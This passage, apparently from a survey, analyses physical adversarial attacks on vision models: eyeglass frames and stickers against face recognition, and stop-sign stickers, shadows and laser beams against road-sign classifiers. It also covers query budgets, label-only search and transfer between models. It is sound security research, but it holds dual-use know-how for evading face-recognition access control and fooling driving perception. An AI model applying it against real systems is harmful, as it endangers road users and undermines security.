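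Suppose an attack works under 80 of 100 sampled transformations. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, so the true rate over T probably lies between about 72% and 88%. Halving the standard error would take 400 transformations. A rival design that scored 85% on its own 100 transformations would not be clearly better. If the attacker tests many designs on the same 100 transformations and reports the best score, that score will also tend to be too high, because it is partly due to luck.

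More samples reduce this error but don't make the transformations in T more like conditions on a real street. Feng and colleagues put two sets of stickers on a real stop sign, one designed to make a classifier label it a 30 km/h speed limit sign and the other a pedestrian sign. In simulation, their transform-robustness was 86% and 79% respectively. In 210 photographs of each design, taken outdoors and under two kinds of indoor lighting, the success rates were 95.7% and 94.3%.

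The physical test was probably easier than the simulation. The simulation drew rotations evenly from −50° to 50°, so about 70% were steeper than 15°, compared with only three of the 14 camera positions in the physical test. A simulated rate can therefore be too low or too high, depending on how its mix of views compares with the real one.

### The spectacle frames of 2016

Sharif and colleagues began with single-colour eyeglass frames, placed them digitally on photographs of the wearer and used the model's gradients to recolour them. To make one design work across a set of photographs of the same person, they minimised the total classification loss over the set, plus weighted penalties for roughness and unprintable colours. They printed the result on glossy paper with an ordinary inkjet printer for about 22 cents and stuck it to a real pair of glasses. The standard frames covered about 6.5%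 of the face image.

The physical tests used the 143-person model and a smaller one trained to recognise ten people. Digital versions of the frames had succeeded in every dodging and impersonation attempt on both models. With printed frames, impersonation succeeded 68% of the time on average. The success rate was 88% to 100% for four of the six pairings of wearer and model, but only about 16% for the other two. Printing may not explain the whole difference between the digital and physical results, since the digital tests also included other attackers.

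Three of the researchers wore the frames themselves. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without exterior windows, and kept a neutral expression while changing pose slightly. Sharif and colleagues considered these conditions realistic for access control inside a building, but not for street surveillance, where an attacker may not control the light or the distance. All four of their impersonations on Face++ succeeded, but they never printed the frames used in those attacks.

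Later work has built on the frames more than it has challenged them. In *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), the same team reported wearable glasses that improved on previous attacks. *FACESEC*, a framework for evaluating the robustness of face recognition, uses the frames as its representative physical attack. Using the frames as a standard test does not show that the 2016 success rates would hold for other wearers or in daylight.

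### The stop-sign stickers of 2017

Road signs are a harder setting because distance, angle and light all change as a car approaches. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* introduced a method for them called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It minimises

λ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + E[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y*)],

where δ is the change to the sign, M the mask and NPS the non-printability score. The last term is the average error J between the model's output and the wanted label y*, taken over many images xᵢ of the sign. Tᵢ moves the pattern along with the sign, so that it turns when the sign turns. The images included real photographs from different distances and angles as well as synthetic variations, because the RP2 team expected purely synthetic ones to miss some physical effects.

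To find where stickers would have the most effect, the team first let the program alter the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated the changes in a few places. They then placed the mask, shaped to resemble graffiti, over those places and ran the search again.

They tested the altered signs on two classifiers they had trained, one on American signs and the other on German signs with American stop signs added. In the stationary test, they photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. A trial counted only if the model recognised the unaltered sign from the same position. In the drive-by test, they filmed from a car that started about 250 feet away on a straight track and travelled at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame.

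A poster covering the whole stop sign made the American classifier output the target label, "Speed Limit 45", in every image of both the stationary and drive-by tests. Abstract black and white stickers did so from all 15 stationary positions and in 84.8% of drive-by frames, while stickers spelling out "LOVE" and "HATE" worked from only 10 of the 15 positions. On the German classifier, abstract stickers worked from 12 of the 15 positions and in 87.5% of drive-by frames.

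Success in all 15 trials doesn't establish that the attack's true success rate is close to 100%. Even if the trials were independent, an attack with a true success rate of 82% would succeed in all 15 about one time in 20. The model also assigned "Speed Limit 45" a probability below 0.5 from four of the 15 positions. A system that required a probability of at least 0.5 would have rejected those answers, reducing the success rate to 73%.

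The attack also depended on cropping, which the team had done by hand to place the sign in the position the attack was designed for. When they retested the abstract stickers with partly random crops, the target label appeared in 70% of cases on the American classifier and 60% on the German one, down from 100% and 80%. Some wrong label still appeared in 90% and 100% of cases, so the stickers still prevented the classifiers from recognising the stop sign more reliably than they produced a particular speed-limit label. Sensitivity to cropping may help explain the failure against detectors in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*.

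Feng and colleagues later reused the German classifier and a similar set of camera positions, but used a detector for most of the cropping. Their high success rates support the claim that stickers can fool this kind of classifier without hand-cropped images. However, they used different stickers and a small classifier from the same line of research, so the result is little evidence about other models.

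### What can carry the pattern

The carrier is the material or light that brings the pattern into the scene. It determines how much of the image the attacker can change, and whether they can change it again after a failure. The right-hand column of the table lists likely causes of failure, not measured losses.

| Carrier | What the attacker controls | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a sign | Colour and shape of a few areas | Misplacement; distance, which shrinks them to a few pixels |
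| Poster over a sign | Colour of the whole sign | Glare, creases and faded ink |
| Spectacle frames | A small area close to the eyes | Slipping; turns of the head |
| Hats, face masks and face stickers | A larger area of the forehead or lower face | Folds and curves; a request to uncover the face |
| Make-up | Colour directly on the skin | Uneven application; sweat and smudging |
| Projected or infrared light | Brightness and pattern, adjustable on the spot | Strong daylight; movement out of the beam |
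| Vehicle coverings | Several sides of a car | Curved panels, dirt and reflections |

Wei and colleagues note that printed patches are hard to update, while an attacker can adapt light more easily. Light can also be hard to notice, as in *Invisible Mask*, where the infrared device was small and bystanders could not see its beam. *Adversarial camera stickers* puts a sticker on the lens, so the attacker needs access to the camera instead of the object.

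Within each row, the printing materials and the camera also affect how well an attack works. Wang, Liu and colleagues expect a high-resolution printer and smooth art paper to preserve more of the pattern than a cheaper printer and ordinary paper. By the same reasoning, a camera with more pixels can make an attack stronger, because it records more of the detail the attack depends on. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites earlier evidence that differences in how cameras process images strongly affect whether a patch keeps working.

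### Four grades of evidence

Evidence that an attack is physically realisable comes in four grades. The weakest is simulation, in which a program transforms digital images. Next is a print-and-photograph test, in which researchers make the object and photograph it from fixed or hand-picked positions. In a stronger test, someone wears the object while moving, or drives past it. The strongest test is against a production system, using its own camera and software.

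Most published work does not test attacks on complete systems, such as phone unlocking and payment apps. In their survey of attacks on face recognition, Wang, Zhou and colleagues cite 26 studies for laboratory testing and four for tests on complete systems.

The following results come from studies that measured the same kind of attack at two or more grades. All figures are success rates except those in the last row.

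| Attack | Simulation | Print and photograph | Driven past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, speed-limit stickers | 86% | 95.7% | 97.5% |
| Feng and colleagues, pedestrian-sign stickers | 79% | 94.3% | 82.1% |
| RP2 abstract stickers, American classifier | – | 100% | 84.8% |
| RP2 abstract stickers, German classifier | – | 80% | 87.5% |
| Yuan and Zhang, seven objects | 51.72% | 45.26% | – |
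| Fall in detector confidence, from 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.07 | – |

The last row comes from *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025). Digital patches lowered average detector confidence from 0.97 to 0.66, but printed ones lowered it only to 0.90, so less than a quarter of the effect remained. The study attributes the loss partly to colour errors in printing and reports that 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches. That percentage includes any pixel that changed at all, so it doesn't measure the size of the changes.

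Yuan and Zhang's overall loss of 6.5 points combines large errors in both directions. They printed patches, attached them to three road signs and four household or office objects, and took an average of about 305 photographs of each scene. For every photograph, they also made a digital version in which software warped the flat patch to fit the view. Within a metre and almost face-on, the printed patches succeeded in 62.57% of photographs, against 50.02% for the digital versions. At 15° to 45°, the printed patches succeeded in only 30.22%, against 57.66%, and at steeper angles they almost never worked. Yet at one to three metres and more than 45°, they succeeded in 66.89%. Some of this contrast may reflect which objects supplied the photographs for each range.

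Their own method, which builds the patch into a 3D reconstruction of the scene, predicted 45.96% overall, within one percentage point of the physical result. Beyond three metres, it overestimated success by about 15 to 17 points, which is a serious limit for road signs because a car has to recognise them from much further away.

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* reports a simulated success rate of 12.1% for printed decals. The physical data, from two die-cast model vehicles, were consistent with a rate of up to 13.3%, so the paper concludes that this sample was too small to reveal any gap between simulated and physical performance. In the control tests, any object of similar size had much of the effect that researchers commonly credit to an adversarial pattern. A physical success rate therefore needs a comparison with a plain patch as well as with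 no patch.

Recent evidence is thinner on how attacks perform when they are worn or driven past. Kaznacheev and colleagues' forehead patch did worse against ArcFace when worn than in digital tests, but the criterion for success changed between the two. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports high success in both stages of its testing, which used photographs of printed images containing patches and then printed patches placed in real scenes. Photographing a printed scene tests the effects of the ink and the camera, but it cannot reproduce how distance and viewing angle change as a car approaches.

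The drive-by figures in the table also rest on few trials. Feng and colleagues' 82.1% is 32 of 39 frames, which would have a standard error of six points even if neighbouring video frames were independent, and they are not. A high rate on such frames also does not establish success at the fourth grade. Wang, Xie and colleagues have since tested RP2 on production cars, where the outcome depends on more than how a single classifier labels a cropped image.

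## Query budgets: what asking the target costs

Feng and colleagues needed an average of 131,000 queries to find each of the two sticker designs that they photographed on a real stop sign. They ran the sign classifier themselves, so the queries required little more than computing time. An attacker querying someone else's product would also face delay, fees and rate limits, which Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) mention in *STROKE* as drawbacks of every call to a deployed model.

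A query budget is the largest number of queries an attacker can make before giving up. Papers usually report it next to the average number of queries an attack used, and the two can differ widely. An attack with a budget of 10,000 may need only 200 for most images.

### What the number counts

Some attacks use their queries on a single photograph, others on a pair of faces, and others on a patch meant to work for any wearer or any scene. The number of queries per use therefore depends on how often the attacker can reuse the result. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* presents PatchBandit, which designs a new patch for each image, and reports that it needs over three orders of magnitude fewer queries than the 110,000 used by Lapid and colleagues. But Lapid and colleagues designed one patch for many images. The comparison also relies on a median of 49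 queries per image, while the paper's results table gives a median of 1,079 for the same success rate. At 1,079 queries per image, PatchBandit would use more queries in total once it had attacked 102 images.

Leaving out failed attempts can also distort the average. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) compared six attacks that use only the model's output label, each with a budget of 10,000 queries per image. On one classifier, HopSkipJump averaged 589 queries and RayS averaged 470, but RayS fooled the classifier on every image and HopSkipJump on only 29.5% of them. The averages must exclude failures, because the 70.5% of images on which HopSkipJump failed, at 10,000 queries each, would alone bring its average to 7,050.

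Gupta and colleagues instead count every failure as using the full query budget. Their attack on the ResNet-50 classifier succeeded on 98.4% of 500 images and averaged 796 queries per image. The eight failures add 160 queries to that average, and the successful attacks alone averaged about 646. Both conventions are valid, but a reader comparing averages from two papers needs to know which one each paper used.

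Which model receives the queries also matters. Kaznacheev and colleagues sent all of theirs to a stand-in for the target. A budget of that kind measures how much computing the design needs, not how many times the attacker has to query the target.

### Searching with only a yes or a no

Many face recognition products reveal only whether they accept a face. In *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) present the evolutionary attack, a search method designed for this situation. The attacker has a photograph x and wants an almost identical image that the system misidentifies. Small changes to x give no guidance, because the system's answer is the same whether a change helped a little or not at all.

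The search therefore starts with an image that already fools the system and moves it towards x. The starting image is a photograph of the person the attacker wants to be taken for, or, if the attacker only wants to dodge recognition, it can be random noise. At each step the program changes the current image slightly and queries the model. It keeps the new image only if the model still gives the wrong answer and the image is closer to x. The attacker uses the queries to make the difference from x harder to see.

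Changing all the pixels at random is the simplest way to choose a step, but it fails because an image contains so many values. A face crop of 112 by 112 pixels in three colours has n = 37,632 values, and in a space with that many dimensions a random direction is almost exactly at right angles to any direction chosen beforehand. The typical cosine between the two is 1/√n, or about 0.005. If r is the distance still to go and z is a step at right angles to the path, Pythagoras's theorem gives the new distance as √(r² + |z|²), which is always larger than r.

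Dong and colleagues set the random change in each number to a standard deviation of σ = 0.01r. Over 37,632 numbers, that adds up to a step about 1.9 times as long as the remaining distance, so the new image would typically be 2.2 times as far from x as the old one. Much smaller steps would land closer more often, but each would gain almost nothing. The paper proves a general limit. If the random changes have the same spread in every direction, the chance that an unbiased step brings the image closer is at most

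4r² / (σ²n²).

With σ = 0.01r and n = 37,632, this is about one in 35,000, and the true chance is far lower. An attacker can measure the distance without querying the model, so the wasted steps need not all use queries. But the search still makes almost no progress, because it so rarely finds a closer image.

The remedy is to add a bias by moving the image a fraction μ of the way towards x after drawing each random step. If μ is too large, the image soon stops fooling the model, and if it is too small, the search progresses slowly. The program therefore raises μ when more than one in five recent steps succeeded and lowers it when fewer did.

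Two further changes shrink the search. The program draws its random step on a coarse grid of 45 by 45 points in three colours (6,075 numbers) and smoothly enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. It also changes only a twentieth of those numbers (about 300) at a time, favouring the ones that helped in earlier steps. In dodging tests on ArcFace with 10,000 queries, learning from earlier steps reduced the mean squared error from 0.00042 to 0.00026, and the full method, with the coarse grid, reduced it to 0.000052. The grid thus accounts for most of the reduction in error, although an even coarser grid of 15 by 15 points left relatively large distortions.

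Dong and colleagues compared their attack with earlier label-only methods on 500 pairs of faces. The boundary attack takes a random walk along the border between right and wrong answers. The optimisation attack searches for the direction in which that border is nearest. The table below converts the methods' errors for impersonation on ArcFace into a typical change per pixel value, on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

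| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary | 12.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Boundary | 36.1 | 24.5 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Optimisation | 32.3 | 21.3 | 14.6 | 2.2 |

The evolutionary attack has its greatest advantage at 5,000 queries. By 100,000 queries, the boundary attack performs nearly as well, so calling one method "better" means little without specifying the query budget.

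These results also show that a digital query budget is a poor guide to a physical one. After 10,000 queries, the evolutionary attack has reduced its change to the image to about 1.6 levels, which would be lost in the 22.9 levels of printing and scanning error that Sharif and colleagues measured. Further queries shrink the change, making it harder for a person to notice but also less likely to survive printing.

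### Ten pairs on a commercial service

Dong and colleagues also tested a commercial face-comparison service run by Tencent. They chose ten pairs of photographs of different people and tried to make the service accept each pair as the same person, using at most 10,000 queries per pair. The service returned a similarity score, which they converted to a yes or no using a threshold they set.

The evolutionary attack left a typical change of 12.9 levels per pixel value, compared with 32.6 for the boundary attack and 33.3 for the optimisation attack. On ArcFace, the evolutionary attack had reached about the same distortion after only 1,000 queries. A fourth method found no adversarial image within the budget. It estimates a score from yes-or-no answers by submitting about 25 noisy copies of each candidate, and a single step needs some 40 candidates, or around 1,000 queries.

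In this test, the researchers uploaded image files, and nobody printed or wore anything. It shows that an outsider could fool this service in 2019 with yes-or-no answers and enough uploads. Ten pairs give only a rough idea of how much distortion this takes, and the test provides no evidence about whether the attack would work against a camera at a door.

Query budgets for digital attacks have fallen since then. Older label-only attacks measure exactly how far an image can move in each direction before its label changes, which takes RayS about ten queries per measurement. Wang and colleagues noticed that a search only needs to find the better of two directions, so their ADBA method tests both at the same trial distance. If only one of the two images fools the model, its direction is better. A well-chosen distance gives this result about half the time, so a comparison takes two attempts on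 average, at two queries each. In tests on six image classifiers, the best version of ADBA averaged between 198 and 686 queries, with success rates above 99%.

Those averages are not directly comparable with the figures for faces. ADBA stops as soon as any wrong label appears and no pixel value has changed by more than 5% of its range, or about 13 levels. Dong and colleagues kept querying to make the change smaller. ADBA's images are also digital files, and the method does nothing to make them robust to printing or a change of angle.

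### What robustness adds to the bill

GRAPHITE, the method of Feng and colleagues, also receives only labels, but it has to find stickers that work from many viewpoints. It first digitally overlays an image of the desired sign on the real one, so that a stop sign, for example, looks like a speed limit sign. It then removes the overlay piece by piece, keeping the parts that most affect the classifier's output. Finally, it adjusts the colours of the remaining parts so that the design works from more viewpoints.

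To decide which pieces matter, the program removes one small square at a time and measures how far the transform-robustness drops. For each measurement, it submits the image under n simulated transformations, so ranking P squares takes n × P queries. If there were 500 squares and 100 transformations, the ranking would use 50,000 queries before the program chose any piece to remove. Each step of the colour adjustment tests the current design and ten random variations at 100 queries each, so the 20,000 queries that Feng and colleagues allow for this stage are enough for only about 18 steps.

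The transformations test whether the design survives changes of angle and light, and they also turn a yes-or-no answer into something like a score. A single view rarely reveals whether a small square is useful, because removing it usually leaves the label unchanged. Over 100 views, removing the square may lower the number of successes from 83 to 79, which shows that it was useful.

Feng and colleagues ran the attack on 43 types of sign, trying to get each type misread as every other type, which made 1,806 pairings. They then tried versions that used fewer queries.

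| Version of GRAPHITE | Average queries | Transform-robustness | Share of image changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares ranked, 100 transformations | 126,000 | 77.8% | 16.6% |
| Squares in random order, 100 transformations | 62,100 | 76.4% | 17.2% |
| Squares in random order, one transformation | 572 | 19.9% | 11.0% |

The last two rows differ in the number of transformations, and the first of them uses 109 times as many queries as the second, close to the factor of 100 expected from the multiplication. The extra queries are worthwhile because they raise transform-robustness by 56.5 percentage points. Ranking the squares then doubles the number of queries, which adds another 1.4 points and makes the sticker slightly smaller.

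The paper's abstract gives an average of 566 queries for the version that needs the fewest. That average covers only the 92.2% of pairings where the design worked under at least one of the tested transformations, and including the rest raises it to 572. These designs work digitally and have some chance of working elsewhere. Their average transform-robustness is 19.9%, so they fail in about four out of five simulated views.

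Robustness alone takes relatively few queries if the design can cover most of the sign, but a design that is both small and robust takes many more. In a preliminary test on 90 pairings, a version that mostly adjusted colours reached 98% transform-robustness with 5,500 queries, but its designs covered 97% of the image, which is close to putting up a different sign. Adding transformations to an existing label-only attack, by contrast, took almost two million queries on average and still changed 59% of the image.

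The designs that took many queries to find also worked on a real stop sign. Outdoors, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in all 70 photographs of each design. Indoors, the speed-limit stickers succeeded in 92.9% of photographs with the lights off and 94.3% with them on, and the pedestrian stickers in 97.1% and 85.7%, respectively. The classifier recognised the untouched sign in at least 95.7% of photographs under each kind of lighting, so ordinary errors cannot explain these results. Feng and colleagues took all 420 photographs after the search had finished and did not use the classifier's answers to change the designs.

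### Seven hours or 87 days

The time needed for 126,000 queries depends on the system being queried. Gupta and colleagues report that their attack on ResNet-50 took 0.22 seconds of computing per image, using one data-centre graphics processor and testing many images together. The attack averaged 796 queries per image, which works out to about 3,600 queries a second. At that rate, 126,000 queries would take about 35 seconds.

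The table shows some slower cases. The middle column assumes a service that accepts 20 queries a minute.

| Queries | Five a second | 20 a minute | One physical trial a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 572 | 1.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 9.5 hours |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 8.3 hours | 6.9 days |
| 126,000 | 7 hours | 4.4 days | 87.5 days |

Even the last column leaves out the time needed to make the designs. At 100 views per design, 126,000 queries cover about 1,260 designs. If printing and mounting each one took ten minutes, that would add 210 hours. However, the column overstates the time needed for testing. A camera moving past a sign sees it from many positions, so an attacker would not need 100 separate trials to judge one design.

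A service that accepts uploads is well suited to query attacks. The attacker controls every pixel of the image, the same file normally gets the same answer, and a program can send the queries overnight. Some services also return a score. However, the operator sees every query and can charge for it, slow it down or look for runs of near-identical images. The non-adaptive attack of Kim and colleagues avoids sending such runs.

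The advantages are reversed for a car on the road. An attacker who owns or rents the same model can test it without a rate limit and without the manufacturer noticing. But the attacker has to build each candidate, and the only feedback may be a symbol on the dashboard or the way the car behaves. The car's response also varies with the light, its speed and its path, so one failure is weak evidence that the design doesn't work.

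Suppose one sticker works on 80% of passes and another on 60%. The attacker would need about 40 passes with each for the difference to reach two standard errors. At one pass a minute, that comparison takes 80 minutes. A search like GRAPHITE makes hundreds of comparisons, many of them between designs that differ by far less than 20 points. An attacker with a real car would therefore probably search on a computer and use the car to check a few finished designs.

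### Searching six numbers instead of thousands

An attacker can also save queries by searching over fewer variables. Looking only for the best position of a ready-made object, rather than controlling individual pixels, leaves far fewer possibilities to try. Random steps also work better. The typical cosine between a random step and the best direction is 0.005 with 37,632 variables, but 0.41 with six. With six variables, a large part of the step therefore helps or hurts the attack, and the attacker can tell which from the target's next response.

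*Adversarial Sticker* (Wei, Guo and Yu, 2021) took this furthest. It uses an ordinary cartoon-style sticker and searches over its position on the face and its angle. The sticker may not cover the eyes or mouth, partly to avoid disturbing the check for a live face. The program begins with 120 random placements, reads the model's scores, keeps the better placements and tries new ones near them. This works because successful placements tend to lie close together. They formed one or more clusters on about 97% of the faces where the sticker could fool the model.

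The two-number search is small enough to try every allowed placement, which is rarely possible and shows how much an efficient search misses. Against FaceNet, trying every placement took an average of 11,640 queries and fooled the model on 79.5% of faces, while the guided search took 478 and reached 76.3%. On the two other models, the guided search also came within about four percentage points of the exhaustive search, with roughly a twentieth to a twenty-sixth of the queries. A standard evolutionary search over the same two numbers took 1,107 queries and fooled FaceNet on only 29.0% of faces, so a small search space does not help much without a suitable algorithm.

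Searching only over the sticker's placement also limits how often the attack can succeed. In the exhaustive test, no placement worked on at least a fifth of the faces, so more queries would not have helped. Impersonation succeeded less often, in 29.5% to 51.1% of cases, even though the researchers made it easier by targeting the person the model already ranked second. On a commercial face recognition service, dodging succeeded on 39% to 46% of faces with roughly 470 to 520 queries.

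For the physical test, Wei and colleagues put real stickers on people's faces at the computed positions and filmed them turning their heads. For the nine people in the results table, the three models misidentified 82% to 98% of frames. These rates are higher than the digital ones, perhaps because the table covers only some of the participants. When the search ignored the curve of the face, the rates fell to between 33% and 60%. The team did not simulate different angles or lighting during the search, so it avoided multiplying its queries as GRAPHITE does. A ready-made sticker also has no printing errors, and a small mistake in placing it matters little if the neighbouring positions work too.

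Six numbers are enough to define a triangular shadow, two coordinates for each corner. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) darkened triangles on pictures of road signs until the classifier's score for the correct label fell below another label's. In *Adversarial Laser Beam*, Duan, Mao and colleagues searched over the colour, angle, position, width and brightness of a beam of light across an object. Both attacks use the model's scores, so each query gives more information than a yes-or-no answer would.

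| Attack and digital target | Numbers searched | Average queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, American road signs | 6 | 91 | 98.2% |
| Shadow, German road signs | 6 | 127 | 90.5% |
| Sticker, road-sign detector | 2 | 435 | 83.5% |
| Sticker, dodging on three face models | 2 | 478 to 629 | 64.1% to 76.3% |
| Light beam, photographs of 1,000 objects | 5 | 834 | 95.1% |

The shadow attack has the most parameters but needs the fewest queries, while the sticker attack has the fewest parameters and the lowest success rates. The number of parameters therefore doesn't determine how many queries an attack needs. The targets also differ, since a shadow can darken much of a small road sign while a face sticker must avoid the features a recogniser relies on most. The shadow's strength matters too: the shadows in the table reduce lightness to 43% of its original value, and when they reduced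 it only to 70%, success on the American signs fell to 72.7% and the average rose to 293 queries. Zhong and colleagues count queries only for successful attacks, so the average for weak shadows would be higher still if failed attacks were included.

The low counts in the table are for single digital images. To prepare a shadow for a real sign, Zhong and colleagues scored every candidate on 11 images, the original and ten altered versions. If the search took as many steps as before, 127 queries would become about 1,400, not counting a second search they ran to make the wrong answer more stable. Outdoors, with a piece of cardboard casting the shadow, the classifier misread a 25 mph sign in all 220 frames of a video and reported 35 mph in 95.9% of them. Indoors, with a torch, it misread four signs in 95% to 100% of frames. However, the researchers marked the sign's position by hand in each outdoor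 frame, so no detector had to find it.

The light beam fooled a classifier in every indoor trial and in 77.4% of outdoor ones. The indoor trials were easy, with three objects against a black background. As with the stickers and the shadows, the search was digital. Duan and colleagues photographed the object, used hundreds of queries on the photograph to find a beam that worked, and then reproduced that beam physically.

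Two attacks from 2026 search larger spaces with a similar number of queries. One, by Gupta and colleagues, draws thin rectangular marks on the image, each with its own position and angle. The attack aims to cover 2% of the image, which at the usual image size leaves room for about 20 marks, or about 60 parameters to search. It still averaged 796 queries on ResNet-50, slightly fewer than the light beam attack needed on the same type of classifier. When the attack had to produce one chosen label, success fell from 98.4% to 43.0% and the average rose to 7,544 queries, out of a maximum of 10,000. Gupta and colleagues say that the marks may look like scratches, but they do not assume that anyone could reproduce them physically.

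PatchBandit comes closer to a physical attack. It chooses the position, pattern and size of a patch together, and enlarges the patch only when the search stalls. On the detector YOLOv5, it suppressed the main object in 77.5% of images, with a median patch area of 8.3% and a median of 1,079 queries. A fixed-size patch covering 14.8% of the image succeeded in 71.1% and needed a median of only 133 queries, so an attacker can save queries by accepting a more conspicuous patch. Adding simulated transformations raised the median query count to 1,582 on YOLOv5 but left it almost unchanged on a detector of a different design, at 288 instead of 290. These query counts come from the digital experiments. In a small print test, a patch made the detector label a bicycle as a motorbike.

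## Transferability: when a design for one model works on another

A transfer attack needs no queries to the target, but it works only if a design made on a substitute model (the source) also works on the target. Transferability is the extent to which it does. It depends on the source, the target and the attacker's goal, so calling a patch "transferable" means little without naming all three. The goal matters a great deal. In *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) note that many methods transfer well when any wrong answer will do, but degrade severely when the attacker needs a particular one.

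Transferability differs from universality, which means one design works for many wearers or scenes, and from physical robustness, which means a design still works after it is printed and photographed. An attack can have any of these properties without the others. The 2017 stop-sign stickers were physically robust against the classifiers they were made for but failed on YOLO. DiPA, the smartphone-screen attack in *From Pixels to Reality*, makes a new patch for each person and targets a camera whose recognition model is unknown, so it is designed for transferability but not universality. Kaznacheev and colleagues designed their forehead patch to have all three properties.

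### How to read a source-by-target table

Zhong and Deng (2020), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, trained the same type of network on four collections of face photographs. They then altered photographs of 100 people so that a model would take each of them for each of 100 others, which makes 10,000 impersonations. No pixel value could change by more than 10 levels out of 255. An attempt succeeded if the target model accepted the pair at a threshold that wrongly accepts one in 1,000 pairs of strangers. A basic attack gave these success rates, in per cent:

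| Designed on | Tested on VGGFace2 | MS1M | IMDb-Face | WebFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | – | 32.24 | 53.90 | 65.95 |
| MS1M | 25.19 | – | 37.57 | 36.43 |
| IMDb-Face | 15.67 | 12.71 | – | 30.90 |
| WebFace | 7.29 | 4.95 | 11.10 | – |

Each row shows how often designs made on one source model succeeded, and each column shows how often one target model was fooled. The diagonal, where white-box results would go, is blank. The table is far from symmetrical. Designs made on the VGGFace2 model fooled the WebFace model in 65.95% of cases, while designs made on the WebFace model fooled the VGGFace2 model in 7.29%. The average of the twelve rates, 27.8%, greatly overestimates the success of an attacker who has only the WebFace model and greatly underestimates that of one who has the VGGFace2 model.

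### Why a design overfits its substitute

Let F be the substitute's embedding function, x the attacker's photograph, xₜ a photograph of the person to be impersonated, and δ the change to x. The attacker looks for the δ that minimises

‖F(x + δ) − F(xₜ)‖, with no pixel of δ larger than ε.

For dodging, xₜ is another photograph of the attacker, and the attacker maximises the distance. For a physical patch, the attacker replaces x + δ with the photograph with the patch in place and averages the result over simulated changes of angle and light. This expression does not include the target model, so the search does not favour a change that works on the target over one that works only on F.

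Suppose one change lowers a dodger's similarity score by 0.30 on the substitute but only 0.05 on the target, while another lowers it by 0.20 on both. The search picks the first change, although the second would be four times as effective on the target. This is overfitting, as when a student memorises the answers to a practice paper.

Zhong and Deng extended the basic search from 13 steps to 1,500. The distance on the substitute model kept falling, so the design kept improving against that model, but its success on other models barely changed.

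Transfer also depends on what the attacker optimises. The attacker can move the embedding or raise the probability of an identity that the substitute learned in training. From VGGFace2 to WebFace, moving the embedding succeeded in 65.95% of cases and raising the probability in 31.92%. The people in the test are usually not in the training collections, so an attacker who uses probabilities has to aim at whichever training identity the substitute ranks first for the target person, and other models learned a different list of identities. Zhong and Deng suggest that the embedding spaces of different face models have more in common than their lists of identities do.

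### Making a design less specific to one model

Most remedies vary the search from step to step, so that a change has to help under many slightly different conditions before it accumulates. Momentum does this with the direction of travel. At each step, in the version that Yan and Yin describe, the program adds the new gradient, scaled to a standard size, to a running total:

gₙ₊₁ = μ · gₙ + ∇J / ‖∇J‖,

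where J is the loss on the substitute and μ sets how much of the past to keep. Gradients that keep changing direction cancel out, and those that persist add up.

The varied-inputs method randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the picture before computing each gradient. This resembles expectation over transformation, but its purpose is to keep the design from depending on how one network processes one exact arrangement of pixels. Gradient smoothing averages the gradient over slightly shifted copies of the picture, or approximates that average by blurring a single gradient. A model ensemble uses several substitutes instead of one and adds up their losses. In the example above, if the first change lowered the score by only 0.04 on a second substitute, its average reduction would fall to 0.17, below the 0.20 of the change that works everywhere. GenAP instead restricts the search to pictures a generator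 can produce.

Zhong and Deng's own method, DFANet, varies the substitute model itself. A convolutional network passes the image through layers of small filters, and at each of the attack's 1,500 steps DFANet sets a random selection of each layer's outputs to zero, about 10% of them in the networks above. Engineers normally use this technique, called dropout, during training. Here it turns one trained model into a slightly different one at each step, without extra training. The variants hardly differ if too few outputs are zeroed, but zeroing too many leaves them unable to recognise faces and makes their gradients useless.

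The table gives the success rates against the MS1M model, which was the hardest target for every source.

| Search | From WebFace | With dropout | From VGGFace2 | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.95% | 25.82% | 32.24% | 75.91% |
| Momentum | 14.52% | 58.85% | 42.81% | 87.30% |
| Momentum and varied inputs | 50.22% | 64.00% | 78.31% | 86.29% |

The gains from these techniques overlap. When momentum and dropout were already in use, varying the inputs raised the success rate by five points for substitute models trained on WebFace but lowered it by one point for those trained on VGGFace2. The techniques also did not fully make up for a poor substitute, since the best result from WebFace was still below the result from VGGFace2 with dropout alone. Architecture made a similar difference when Zhong and Deng trained the models on the same photographs. With all the techniques combined,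 designs from a ResNet-50 fooled the closely related SENet-50 in 99.68% of cases, while designs from MobileNet, a small network for phones, fooled Inception-ResNet in 64.80%.

### Commercial face services and a commercial camera

Zhong and Deng attacked the Face++ service using ensembles of three models with momentum and varied inputs. At the service's strictest threshold, impersonation succeeded 51.9% to 68.5% of the time, depending on the ensemble, and adding dropout raised the rate by four or five percentage points. At the loosest threshold, the rates with dropout were 83.8% to 88.4%.

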